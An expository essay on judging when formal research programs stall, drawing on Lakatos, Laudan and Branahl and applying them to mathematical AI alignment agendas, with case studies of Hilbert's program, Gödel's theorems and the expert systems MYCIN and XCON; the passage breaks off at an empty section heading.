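# Recognizing When a Formal Research Program in AI Alignment Has Stalled

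## What it means for a formal research program to stall

AI alignment is the field that aims to make artificial intelligence systems act as their designers and users intend, including systems too capable for people to check everything they do. Much of the field is experimental. Researchers train a model, measure how it behaves, and change the training. A smaller part is mathematical. Researchers in this part try to define what an intelligent agent is, prove theorems about idealized agents, and apply the results to systems that engineers can build.

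A formal research program is a sustained effort to reach a practical or scientific goal through definitions, proofs or explicit symbolic rules. Four lines of alignment work fit that description. Researchers in agent foundations, which began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), study the mathematics of agents that reason about themselves and the world they are part of. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on heuristic arguments, which are meant as formal explanations of what neural networks do. Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) sets out an agenda for developing a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that could be used to prove that a particular design is aligned. Provable safety researchers want AI systems that come with a machine-checkable proof that they meet a written specification.

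A formal research program has stalled when it stops getting closer to its stated goal, however many papers its members publish. This definition is hard to apply because a stalled program can keep producing sound results for years, and no single experiment shows that anything is wrong. Philosophers of science faced a similar difficulty in the 1960s and 1970s, when they debated when a scientist should give up a theory that keeps running into problems. Most of the vocabulary for talking about stalled research comes from that debate.

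### Hard core and protective belt

The philosopher Imre Lakatos started from the fact that scientists often keep theories that observation seems to contradict, and are often right to. If the Earth circles the sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), astronomers could not detect this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory. If they had been required to drop a theory at its first failed prediction, they would have rejected the correct one.

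*Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) judges whole programs rather than single theories. A program has a hard core, the few central claims that its members agree not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they revise when a prediction fails. Lakatos illustrates this with an imaginary episode in Newtonian astronomy. A planet strays from its calculated orbit. The astronomer keeps Newton's laws and proposes that a small, unseen planet is pulling on the first. When telescopes find nothing, he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it, and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. Each revision changes only the belt and adds a claim that somebody can check. If the cloud is there, the program has led to a discovery that nobody would have looked for otherwise.

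Lakatos called a program progressive when its revisions keep predicting new facts and those predictions come true at least occasionally. A degenerating program keeps adjusting its theory to known difficulties and predicts no new facts that observation confirms.

Lakatos's account also includes the positive heuristic, the plan that members of a good program have for making their models more realistic. This matters more for formal research than the belt does. Newton first calculated the motion of a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed, point-like sun. He knew the model was false, since his own third law of motion rules out a fixed sun. So he let both bodies revolve around their common center of gravity, then added more planets. He next replaced the points with balls, which delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade, and later let the balls spin and the planets pull on one another. Each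 model rested on an idealization, a simplifying assumption made to get started. These idealizations did no harm because Newton could see roughly how to remove them.

### How long to wait

Lakatos required only that a research program succeed intermittently, and he admitted that this left room for a good deal of stubbornness. Paul Feyerabend thought it left room for any amount. He argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) that Lakatos's standard has no practical force without a time limit, because apparent degeneration may be the beginning of a long advance. But any time limit is open to the objection Lakatos himself had raised against hasty rejection: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

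Lakatos (1970), in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*, replied that Feyerabend had confused appraising a program with advising scientists what to do next. In Lakatos's view, a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating program, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they do not deceive themselves about the risk or "deny its poor public record". He added that journal editors should refuse to publish the papers of scientists who stay with such a program, and that research foundations should refuse to fund them.

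That addition undoes much of the reply, because withholding journals and grants amounts to advising a program to stop, and Lakatos never said when the withholding should begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a revision of June 2026, still describes Feyerabend's dilemma as an open problem. It also recounts how Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, judged in 1974 that the program explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large rises in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental program overtook its rival. Urbach's appraisal may have been a fair reading of the record in 1974, but it was a poor predictor of how the two programs would develop.

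Members of a research program should still keep an honest public record of what they set out to do, what they have done and which expectations failed. A funder with that record has to decide when to stop, but can base the decision on evidence. Without it, anyone can always argue for waiting a little longer, and nobody can say what the waiting has cost so far.

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the American philosopher Larry Laudan judged research traditions by the problems they solve rather than by their novel predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality* places the research tradition, along with Lakatos's research program, among the descendants of Thomas Kuhn's "paradigm". Laudan scored a tradition by the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves, minus the number and importance of the anomalies and conceptual problems it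 creates. Conceptual problems include internal contradictions and clashes with other well-supported theories, so a purely theoretical program's score can fall without any experiment. Laudan also distinguished accepting a tradition, which should depend on its total score, from pursuing it, which can be reasonable if it has recently made rapid progress. A young program with few results may therefore deserve more people even if an old one with a high total does not. However, anyone can inflate the score by splitting one hard problem into ten easy ones and counting each as a solution.

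### Programs that nobody can judge yet

Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, argued that a program is stagnant, rather than progressive or degenerating, when outside limits block the evidence needed to evaluate it at present. Lakatos and Laudan both assumed that such evidence eventually arrives. One of Branahl's cases is the search for particles beyond the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. Today's colliders reach roughly 10⁴ gigaelectronvolts, but some of the proposed particles would show up only near 10¹⁵. The planned successor to the largest collider might reach 10⁵ in some forty years, so physicists may already have written down the right theory without being able to test it.

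Branahl sets four criteria, and a stagnant program has to meet all of them.

1. Pure theorizing: the program has gone without empirical success for so long that its own members regard the lack as a problem. The length of time varies by discipline, and he gives no figure.
2. Singularity: no rival is succeeding where the program is stuck, since a successful rival would show it to be degenerating by comparison. Several programs may coexist if the same obstacle holds up all of them.
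3. Benign epistemic limits: the obstacle lies in instruments, money or perhaps the human intellect. Wrong predictions, bad methods and ill-posed questions do not qualify, and neither does a program that has simply finished its work, as classical mechanics has.
4. Scientific value: the goal matters enough that people go on investing serious effort in it.

Branahl suggests that physicists continue their research, but that funders look for signs of progress before committing to a 20-billion-dollar collider.

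Two of the criteria are weaker than they look. Branahl counts funding and large numbers of active researchers as signs of scientific value, but a fashionable program has plenty of both even when it is degenerating. The third criterion works only if somebody already knows that the question is well posed, which is often what is in dispute. Branahl concedes this about several puzzles in particle physics. His worked examples also all come from fundamental physics.

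One of his points does carry over to alignment. He argues that only a shortage of experiments can make a program stagnant. Where data are plentiful and no theory fits them, the theories are failing, and people can decide to revise or drop them. Neural networks are plentiful, and researchers can inspect every number in them, so a theory of how existing networks work cannot be stagnant for lack of evidence. A theory about systems far more capable than any yet built can be, but only until someone builds them.

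### What can fail when the theorems are true

Lakatos's main test and Branahl's both depend on observation, and no observation refutes a theorem. Counterexamples can refute a mathematical conjecture, however, and Lakatos made his name by studying them. Euler conjectured that in any solid with flat faces, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces equals two. This holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2) but fails for a cube with a smaller cubical hollow inside it, where counting both surfaces gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians can save the conjecture by narrowing the definition of a polyhedron to exclude the hollow cube, but after enough such changes the theorem means only that the formula holds for the solids for which it holds. A formal program can decay in the same way if its members keep adding assumptions until their proofs work, even though every theorem they publish is correct.

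Lakatos also worked out a test for programs that make no empirical predictions. He applied it to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to show how evidence partially confirms scientific theories. Each attempt at the problem raised sub-problems, which raised further sub-problems. Carnap and his followers solved enough of these to appear productive, but they ended up writing technical papers about drawing colored balls from an urn. Lakatos objected to how far this work was from the original question, though he did not dispute that Carnap's reasoning was careful. In the extreme case, he wrote, researchers solve "no other problems but those which one has oneself created". A new problem may turn out to be more important than the old one, so drift is a fault only when the new problems are less interesting than the original and solving them brings nobody closer to solving it.

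A formal research program can fail even if all its theorems are true. The claim connecting its theorems to real AI systems may not hold, its progress may be too slow, or it may require too many resources.

The bridging claim is the assumption that results about an idealized object will hold for, or help with, the real systems of interest. A theorem guarantees its conclusion only where its premises hold. According to Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proving that a design is aligned reduces the problem to becoming confident in the model's assumptions. Similarly, a provably secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is a birthday. Kosoy considers such a proof a large improvement over a chain of informal steps, any of which might hide an assumption, but it is an improvement only if someone then checks the assumptions.

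*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, aims in part to find guarantees for agents that can run on the largest real hardware. Alignment proofs would then apply to actual systems rather than to idealized predictors such as Solomonoff inductors, which no computer can implement. The agenda also contains a claim linking theory to practice that is precise enough to test. Some proposals for supervising very capable AI use a game, such as a debate between two systems before a judge, and the safety proof describes the game's equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy. The guarantee holds only if training brings the systems close enough to that equilibrium, and training runs can test whether it does. If it does not, the theorem is still true but does not show that the trained systems are safe.

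Progress is measurable only if the researchers have named their problems beforehand. Kosoy has. Her starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, and she lists what is wrong or missing:

- AIXI is uncomputable.
- It does well on average over many possible worlds, with no assurance about the actual one.
- Its goals can refer only to what it observes.
- It treats its own position in the universe as privileged.
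- The theory does not show how to recognize real, imperfect agents.

A list like this can be used to estimate whether and when a program will finish. Suppose its goal depends on *N* open problems, and each year its members solve *s* of them and discover *c* new ones. The list shrinks only if *s* is larger than *c*, and it runs out after *N*/(*s* − *c*) years. With twelve open problems, three solved and two discovered each year, that takes twelve years. If the members discover three a year instead, the list never runs out, even though they solve and publish as much as before. Real problems differ in importance, as they do in Laudan's tally, so the formula helps frame the question but doesn't replace judgment.

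A program can become too expensive to continue even when the bridging claim is sound and the list is getting shorter. As Branahl recounts, Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that research grows more expensive as its returns shrink, until society declines to pay, however good the method. Formal work needs few instruments. It mainly needs the time of a small number of people with unusual skills, so continuing a program means giving up the other work they would have done.

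### Four conditions that look alike

When a program has had no recent success, its goal may be impossible, its work may be too slow for a deadline, an outside limit may be blocking it, or it may merely be unfashionable. These cases call for different responses, but they look much the same to an outsider, who sees people leaving and few results that others use.

A goal is impossible when no amount of work by the program's methods will reach it as stated. A program with such a goal is a dead end, and the best evidence for that is a proof. Kosoy's agenda contains a small example. Learning theorists like to bound an agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew from the start which world it was in. Suppose an agent could be in either of two worlds. In the first, action A leads permanently to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and action B to a state that gives 0.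 In the second, the rewards are reversed. The agent doesn't know which world it is in and must choose once. If it picks A, its regret after *T* steps is zero in the first world and about *T* in the second. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is about *T*/2 in both. No algorithm keeps regret small in both worlds, and more talent or funding would not change that. However, the argument rules out only one wording of the goal. Kosoy blames the usual definition of a guarantee and looks for a better one. Rewording a goal rescues it if success would still serve the original purpose; otherwise, the program has quietly abandoned the goal.

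A program is too slow when it is making progress but will reach its goal only after the result has stopped being useful. The philosophers had little reason to consider this, because the missing evidence for Copernican astronomy could take three centuries to arrive without harm, and particle physics has no deadline either. Alignment research has to produce its answers before the systems that need them are in use. Kosoy is fairly optimistic that her agenda leads to a solution but much less sure that the solution will come in time, with most of the work still ahead. A program can therefore be progressive by Lakatos's standard and still be a bad bet. Adding people may help, but only if they can work in parallel. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that adding researchers to an alignment program does little good. Kosoy replies that hers has many problems that people could work on separately now.

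If an outside limit is holding a program back, its members should be able to name the limit and the event that would remove it, such as the arrival of a collider of a certain energy or an AI model with a certain ability. Otherwise, they could use Branahl's category of stagnant programs as a permanent excuse. If the event occurs and the evidence still does not come, the program either was not stagnant in Branahl's sense or no longer is.

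A research program's loss of popularity is, by itself, weak evidence about whether it can succeed. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, taking hydrogen as the unit. But measurements of chlorine kept giving 35.5. Jean Stas, who had worked on the program, declared in 1860 that the idea had no foundation, and many other chemists gave it up. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school established that chemically identical atoms can differ in weight. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of such atoms, and Prout's idea came back in modified form. Lakatos concluded that there had never been a reason to eliminate the program. He also noted that the decisive step was a by-product of distant research, and that Prout's own followers never thought of separating elements by physical means. More funding for them in 1880 might have paid only for more chemical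 purification.

Departures can also slow a program down. If half the researchers leave and the rest solve problems half as fast as the full group did, a program that was only out of favor may become too slow to meet its deadline, and the people who left will seem to have been right.

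## Hilbert's program: a theorem rules out the stated goal

In 1921 the German mathematician David Hilbert proposed a program to secure the foundations of mathematics permanently, and by 1928 he believed that he and his collaborators had almost finished it. In 1930 Kurt Gödel, a 24-year-old logician from Vienna, announced the first of two theorems that ruled out the program's goal as nearly everyone came to understand it.

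### What Hilbert asked for

By 1900 mathematicians reasoned freely about infinite collections, such as the set of all whole numbers. But in 1902 Bertrand Russell published a contradiction in the system Gottlob Frege had built as a foundation for arithmetic. L. E. J. Brouwer, and later Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl, wanted to give up many of the usual arguments about infinity. Hilbert wanted to keep them, and in his Hamburg lecture *Die Grundlagen der Mathematik* (Hilbert, 1928) he announced that he meant to get rid of the foundational questions for good.

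According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Hilbert wanted mathematicians to first write all of mathematics as a formal system, with axioms and rules so explicit that anyone could check a proof by comparing strings of symbols. They would then prove the system consistent, meaning that no derivation in it ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The consistency proof could use only finitary methods, because a proof that relied on infinite collections would assume what the critics doubted.

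Finitary reasoning starts from finite strings of strokes. Anyone can see that two strokes followed by three make the same string as three followed by two, so 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 needs no further support. A claim that there is a prime between two given numbers is also finitary, because it abbreviates a finite list of cases. Without such bounds, a claim that a number with some property exists is not finitary. A general claim such as 1 + *n* = *n* + 1 is acceptable if it means only that the equation will hold for whatever number somebody produces. Consistency is a claim of this general kind, since it means that no string of formulas somebody produces will be a derivation of 0 = 1.

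Weyl asked why the consistency of a game with formulas should give anyone a reason to believe its results. Hilbert had an answer for results that can be checked one number at a time. Suppose the system proves that every number has a certain property, and a calculation can settle whether any given number has it. If some number lacked the property, the calculation showing this could be written as a proof inside the system, and the system would contradict itself. So a consistent system never proves a false result of this kind, even when it uses infinite methods.

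Hilbert gave examples of finitary methods but no general definition. Simpson (1988), in *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program*, does not count this as a defect, because Hilbert planned to produce a proof that was obviously finitary, and one such proof would have been enough. Only someone who wanted to show that no such proof exists would need to know the limits of finitary reasoning.

### How close the program seemed in 1928

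Hilbert's method for proving consistency was to remove the infinite from proofs step by step. Zach explains the simplest case in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*. Let the term *e* stand for some number with property *A*, if there is one. The only axiom about *e* is that if any number *t* has property *A*, then *e* has it too. Suppose someone has derived 0 = 1 using this one term.

1. Write 0 in place of *e* everywhere. Each use of the axiom becomes "if *t* has property *A*, then 0 has it", which a calculation can check.
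2. If all these statements are true, then 0 = 1 follows from true statements about particular numbers by elementary logic, which is impossible.
3. If one of them is false, then its *t* does have property *A*. Write the value of that *t* in place of *e* instead. Every use of the axiom is now true, and the derivation is again impossible.

The method becomes very complicated when such terms are nested, because changing the value of one can make the values of others wrong. In 1924 Hilbert's student Wilhelm Ackermann published a consistency proof for a version of analysis, the theory of the real numbers, but it contained an error. John von Neumann gave a correct proof in 1925, though for a system without the axiom of induction, which is used to prove a statement for all natural numbers by passing from each number to the next. Ackermann then devised a second procedure. He and Paul Bernays, Hilbert's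 main collaborator, thought that it worked for all of elementary arithmetic and would extend to analysis. In France, Jacques Herbrand finished a thesis on proof theory in 1929, and by July 1931 he had a consistency proof for a weak system of arithmetic.

At the international congress in Bologna in 1928, Hilbert reported that the proof for arithmetic was finished and that for analysis only "an elementary finiteness theorem" remained. The goal this theorem was meant to serve was impossible, and Ackermann's proof for arithmetic, which Hilbert counted as finished, was wrong. Someone who estimated the finishing date from the list of open problems, as in the previous section, would have seen only one item left and a capable group working on it.

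An earlier warning came in 1906, when Henri Poincaré objected that Hilbert's first sketch of a consistency proof used induction to justify induction. The objection may have delayed Hilbert, but it did not stop him. He had no obligation to stop, because Poincaré had found a gap in one argument, which a better argument might have closed.

### How Gödel's theorems work

According to Zach, in *Kurt Gödel, 'Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme'*, Gödel was trying to advance Hilbert's program by proving analysis consistent on the assumption that arithmetic is. To do this he needed to define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which he found to be impossible. Provability, however, can be defined within arithmetic. Some true sentences must therefore be unprovable, since otherwise the definition of provability would also define truth.

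Gödel turned formulas into numbers. He assigned 1 to the symbol 0, 3 to the symbol *f* (for "the next number after"), 5 to "not", and so on. To code a string of symbols, he raised the first prime to the code of the first symbol, the second prime to the code of the second, and so on, then multiplied the results. The expression *f*0, which is the system's name for the number one, has the code 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Every number splits into primes in only one way, so factoring 24 recovers the expression. The same method codes a whole proof as one very large number. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* stresses, the coding has to be purely mechanical. A calculation can then determine whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another, and the system can prove the right answer in every case.

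The next step is a sentence about its own provability. Herbrand learned of the result in Berlin and explained it in a letter to his friend Claude Chevalley in December 1930, which von Plato, in *Can Mathematics Be Proved Consistent?*, reproduces. In slightly simplified notation, the construction goes as follows. Some formulas have a blank where a number can go. Let *P*(*x*, *y*) mean that *x* codes a proof of the sentence you get by writing the number *y* into the blank of formula number *y*. Now take the formula "no *x* satisfies *P*(*x*, __)". It has a code number of its own, *b*. Write *b* into its blank, and call the resulting sentence *G*:

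*G*: no *x* satisfies *P*(*x*, *b*).

Writing *b* into the blank of formula number *b* gives *G* itself, so *G* is true exactly when the system contains no proof of *G*.

Suppose the system proves *G*. Then some number *p* codes that proof, and the system can confirm by calculation that *P*(*p*, *b*) holds. But *G* implies that *P*(*x*, *b*) holds for no number *x*, so the system contradicts itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove *G*, so *G* is true.

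Suppose instead that the system proves "not *G*", and so proves that some *x* satisfies *P*(*x*, *b*). If it is consistent, it also proves that 0 does not satisfy the condition, that 1 does not, and so on through all the numbers. No finite selection of these statements is contradictory, but they cannot all be true of the ordinary whole numbers. To exclude this situation, Gödel assumed ω-consistency, a property slightly stronger than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough for a somewhat different sentence. The first incompleteness theorem is that the system, if consistent, neither proves nor refutes a certain sentence.

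The proof of the second theorem reuses the first half of that argument, which assumed only that the system is consistent and used only elementary reasoning about numbers and strings. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel's theorems*, identifies the essential step as repeating the argument inside the system. Let *Con* be the formula expressing that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. The system then proves "if *Con*, then *G*". If it also proved *Con*, it would prove *G*, which a consistent system cannot do. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

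Hilbert wanted to prove the system's consistency with finitary methods, which are much weaker than the system's own. But if the system can express every finitary argument, a finitary proof of its consistency would become a proof of *Con* inside the system, and no such proof exists.

The theorems need several conditions:

- A mechanical procedure can check whether something is a proof in the system.
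- The system contains enough arithmetic, roughly addition and multiplication of whole numbers. In 1932 Gödel assured the set theorist Abraham Fraenkel that his theorem did not conflict with Mojżesz Presburger's work on arithmetic with addition alone, as Mancosu and Zach (2023), in *Some Unpublished Letters by Gödel and von Neumann in the Fraenkel Archive*, report. Elementary algebra and geometry escape too. In an exchange with Simpson, *Hilbert's program and RCF*, Harvey Friedman pointed out that they have a finitary consistency proof.
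- The system is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including *Con*.
- For the second theorem, the formula for "provable" obeys certain rules. For instance, if the system proves a sentence, it must also prove that the sentence is provable. Gödel only sketched this proof, and Hilbert and Bernays published the first detailed version in 1939. Popescu and Traytel (2021), in *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, worked out sufficient conditions with computer-checked proofs.

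None of these conditions mentions finitary methods. Applying the theorem to Hilbert's program requires the further claim that the system can express every finitary argument. This bridging claim connects a result about formal systems with an informal idea of what counts as safe reasoning. Experts agreed about the theorem within weeks but disagreed about the bridging claim for about three years.

### How the experts reached a verdict

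Von Neumann was in the audience when Gödel announced the first theorem in Königsberg in September 1930. On November 20 he wrote to Gödel that he had found the second theorem, but Gödel had submitted a paper containing it three days earlier. Von Neumann was then teaching a course in Berlin on Hilbert's proof theory. Carl Hempel, who attended, later recalled that von Neumann dropped the subject and spent the rest of the course on Gödel's results. In a letter of November 29, quoted in Rédei's *Parallels and Divergencies*, von Neumann concluded that "there is no rigorous justification for classical mathematics". The following June he told the philosopher Rudolf Carnap that Hilbert's aims were unachievable, though nothing in them was false.

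Gödel wrote in his 1931 paper that the second theorem did not contradict Hilbert's view, because there might be finitary proofs that the system cannot express. In January 1931 Bernays wrote to him that von Neumann's conclusion followed if the system could express all finitary reasoning, but that he considered it unsettled whether it could. Herbrand's consistency proof made Gödel's possibility credible, since it was finitary by everyone's standards, yet the weak system it proved consistent could not express it. Herbrand conjectured that nobody would ever find a finitary proof that a stronger system could not express. As Mancosu and Zach recount, Gödel replied that the conjecture hardly made sense without a definition of "finitary proof", and he thought that nobody could give one.

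By 1933 Gödel had come to agree with von Neumann. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by about 1934 nearly all logicians accepted that ordinary arithmetic can express every method Hilbert's school had treated as finitary before 1931. Three philosophers later disagreed about what Hilbert meant by "finitary", but his goal is impossible under all three of their definitions. Charles Parsons's definition is so narrow that it excludes even exponentiation. William Tait identifies finitary reasoning with primitive recursive arithmetic, a system without statements about infinite totalities. Georg Kreisel's definition extends to everything that first-order arithmetic can prove.

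The theorem also exposed mistakes in accepted work. Early in 1931 Gödel, Bernays and von Neumann realized that Ackermann's second proof must contain an error, though nobody knew where. Von Neumann soon found an example on which the procedure fails. Bernays and Hilbert had a nearly complete draft of a book on the foundations of mathematics. According to *A Most Interesting Draft for Hilbert and Bernays' "Grundlagen der Mathematik"* (Wirth, 2018), they withdrew it because the results of Herbrand and Gödel had completely changed the field. Hilbert stopped working on foundations, and Bernays alone wrote the two volumes that appeared in 1934 and 1939. He still sought consistency proofs, and asked how far one would have to extend the finitary methods to get them.

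### What survived

Gerhard Gentzen answered that question for arithmetic in 1936. He defined steps that simplify a proof, and gave every proof a measure of complexity that each step lowers. If the steps always end, any supposed proof of 0 = 1 can be reduced to a simple form in which no contradiction can be proved.

It is hard to show that the steps end, because the measure is not an ordinary number. A simpler measure of this kind is a pair such as (2, 3). A step lowers the pair if it lowers the first number, whatever happens to the second, or if it keeps the first and lowers the second. From (2, 3) a process might go to (2, 2) and then to (1, 1,000,000). It can now take many more steps, but it must eventually stop because the first number can fall only twice. Gentzen needed a far longer ordering of this kind, whose length mathematicians write as ε₀. His proof assumes that no process can go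 down this ordering forever, and Gödel's theorem implies that arithmetic cannot prove that assumption.

Gentzen called the assumption indisputable. Simpson replies that it is "by no stretch of the imagination" finitary, and that Gentzen's work, though valuable, does not contribute to Hilbert's program. Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, writes that the consistency proof lets the infinite back in through a back door. All three can be right, since people may find a principle convincing even if it isn't finitary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes that the second theorem limits what a system can prove about itself and leaves room for a conclusive proof by other means. Still, Gentzen's proof would not have served Hilbert's purpose, because a critic who doubted infinite methods had no reason to grant the assumption.

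Hilbert had also asked for a decision procedure, a mechanical method that determines whether any given formula of logic is valid. Members of his school solved special cases throughout the 1920s. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no general method exists. To prove this, Turing first had to define what a mechanical method is. The abstract machine he described became a foundation of computer science, so a precise question with a negative answer led to more than most of the positive results had.

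Simpson kept Hilbert's finitary standard but gave up the demand that it cover all of mathematics. He took Tait's definition of finitary reasoning and asked how much mathematics can be proved from finitarily safe axioms, meaning axioms that prove a general statement with checkable instances only if it already has a finitary proof. The system he relied on most, WKL₀, includes the axiom that every infinite tree of zeros and ones contains an infinite path. Friedman had shown that WKL₀ is safe in this sense, and Wilfried Sieg found a way to turn its proofs of such statements into finitary ones. WKL₀ still proves many standard theorems, including that a continuous function on a closed rectangle reaches a maximum.

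Simpson found such theorems through reverse mathematics, in which one derives axioms from theorems to learn which axioms each theorem requires. The usual proof that differential equations have solutions near a starting point uses the Ascoli lemma, which requires a system stronger than WKL₀. Simpson tried to show that the existence theorem also requires the stronger system. When he failed, he looked for and found a proof in WKL₀, although it was much harder than the textbook proof.

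Simpson estimated that at least 85% of existing mathematics fits into safe systems of this kind, though that figure is an expert's guess. He said it was premature to declare Hilbert's program dead, but conceded that his piecemeal method is less sweeping than Hilbert's plan. This partial success still serves the original purpose, since it defends much of the mathematics of the infinite by means that critics of such mathematics accept.

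The philosopher Michael Detlefsen tried to save more of Hilbert's program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that *Con* is only one way to express consistency, and that a system might prove another. For example, if a derivation counts as a proof only when no shorter derivation leads to the opposite conclusion, a system can prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1. Critics answer that Hilbert would probably have rejected such definitions. This one makes consistency easy to prove by ignoring the derivations that would reveal a contradiction, so someone worried about hidden contradictions learns nothing from the proof.

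Detlefsen does better against Craig Smorynski, who argued that the first theorem already defeats the program. Smorynski assumed that the program required a finitary proof of every checkable general statement provable by infinite methods, and sentences like *G* violate this requirement. Detlefsen replied that Hilbert needed only that infinite methods never contradict finitary ones. On that reading, Smorynski's objection fails, but the consistency proof is still missing.

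### Could a theorem refute an alignment agenda?

Gödel could refute Hilbert's goal because Hilbert had defined what a formal system is, what consistency means and what a proof would have to show. Hilbert left only "finitary" undefined, and after the theorem the dispute continued over what that term meant. Informal objections such as Poincaré's did not define these terms, and they had not settled the question in 25 years.

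Alignment research has many more terms that, like "finitary", lack a precise definition. Researchers can try to build an aligned system without defining "aligned", because one convincing example would be enough, just as one obviously finitary proof would have been enough for Hilbert. But they can't prove that the goal is impossible without defining the word first. An undefined goal therefore can't be refuted, even if nobody left it vague on purpose, so the absence of an impossibility proof is weak evidence that the goal is achievable.

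Some parts of alignment agendas are, like Hilbert's program, precise enough for a theorem to refute. Kosoy's two-worlds example refutes one definition of a guarantee for learning agents. Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's second theorem, blocks the simplest way for an agent to trust its own proofs. Turing's work implies that no checker can decide, for every possible program, whether it meets a given specification. Provable safety researchers can accept this because they only want systems that engineers design together with a proof. Each result rules out one version of a goal and shows researchers what to change. The overall goals, such as a general theory of agents or a proof that a system is safe in the ordinary sense, are not yet that precise.

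Researchers can look for such a theorem before they agree on one definition. Parsons, Tait and Kreisel defined "finitary" differently, but the stated goal of Hilbert's program is unattainable under all three definitions. Alignment researchers could write down several candidate definitions of their goal and check whether a single argument rules out all of them. If it rules out only some, the program can still aim for the others.

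## Expert systems: each gain costs more than the last

The people who built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s never had a goal as precise as Hilbert's, so no theorem could count against it. An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist's judgment by applying rules written by people. Several worked well, and one reportedly saved its owner tens of millions of dollars a year. Some researchers also hoped that a program with enough rules would understand the world well enough to learn the rest by itself. Evidence against that hope built up over decades in the form of rising costs and missed dates.

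### How a rule leads to a conclusion

An expert system has a knowledge base of rules and an inference engine, a general program that finds the rules that apply to a case and draws conclusions from them. Developers teach the system something new by adding a rule, without changing the engine.

Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues built MYCIN at Stanford in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics for serious infections. One of its rules, put into everyday English, was:

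If the organism is gram-positive (it holds a certain dye), is round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

The 0.7 is a certainty factor, an expert's estimate of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). MYCIN worked backward from a question, such as which organism was causing the infection. It looked for rules that could answer the question, then for the facts those rules required, and it prompted the physician for any fact it could not derive. Physicians could mark an answer as uncertain, and *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from a session in June 1978, includes instructions for doing so.

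Suppose the laboratory is certain about the dye and the shape (1.0 each) but only fairly sure about the chains (0.8). MYCIN took the lowest of the three values, since a set of conditions is no more certain than its least certain one, and multiplied it by the rule's factor, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Suppose a second rule, based on where the infection began, supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.4. It closes 40% of the remaining gap to certainty, so the total is 0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56), or about 0.74. This calculation is reasonable only if the two rules use separate evidence, which the people writing the rules had to ensure.

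### Two early successes

The first formal test of MYCIN, on bloodstream infections, was encouraging but hard to interpret. According to *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, the evaluators were not blinded, and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment for each case. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) ran a better test. They gave ten meningitis cases to MYCIN and collected treatments from nine human sources: five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a fellow, a resident, a medical student, and the physicians who had treated the patients. Eight outside experts then rated the treatments without knowing which came from the computer.

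The experts rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable. The five faculty specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. Eight experts each rated ten cases, so MYCIN received 52 approvals out of 80 and the best specialist received 50. This is good evidence that MYCIN could match specialists on such cases, but no evidence that it was better. Nobody scored above 65%. The experts disagreed so much that the program had no single body of expert opinion to copy.

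Physicians never used MYCIN in routine care. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had written that it ran only in a research setting and needed further evaluation. The 1979 test provided some of that evaluation, but other obstacles remained. A consultation could take half an hour of typing. The program ran on a large shared research computer with no link to patients' records, and nobody had settled who would be liable for bad advice. It covered only a few kinds of infection, and somebody would have had to revise its rules whenever journals reported a new drug or side effect.

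The second success was commercial. Customers of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer maker, assembled their own systems from a long list of components. Some orders lacked essential parts, and others combined incompatible ones. Technical editors corrected the orders by hand, which delayed production, and DEC's attempts to automate the job with conventional programs had failed. In 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a rule-based system, which DEC later called XCON. Starting from the order, XCON added or placed a component whenever the partly completed configuration matched a rule's conditions, until the configuration was complete.

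By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, which puts the savings at $25 million a year. According to a University of Auckland account, DEC claimed savings of about $40 million a year, and the system cost many millions to build. Savings from avoided mistakes are hard to count, but either figure would make XCON a success.

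### The costs that came with size

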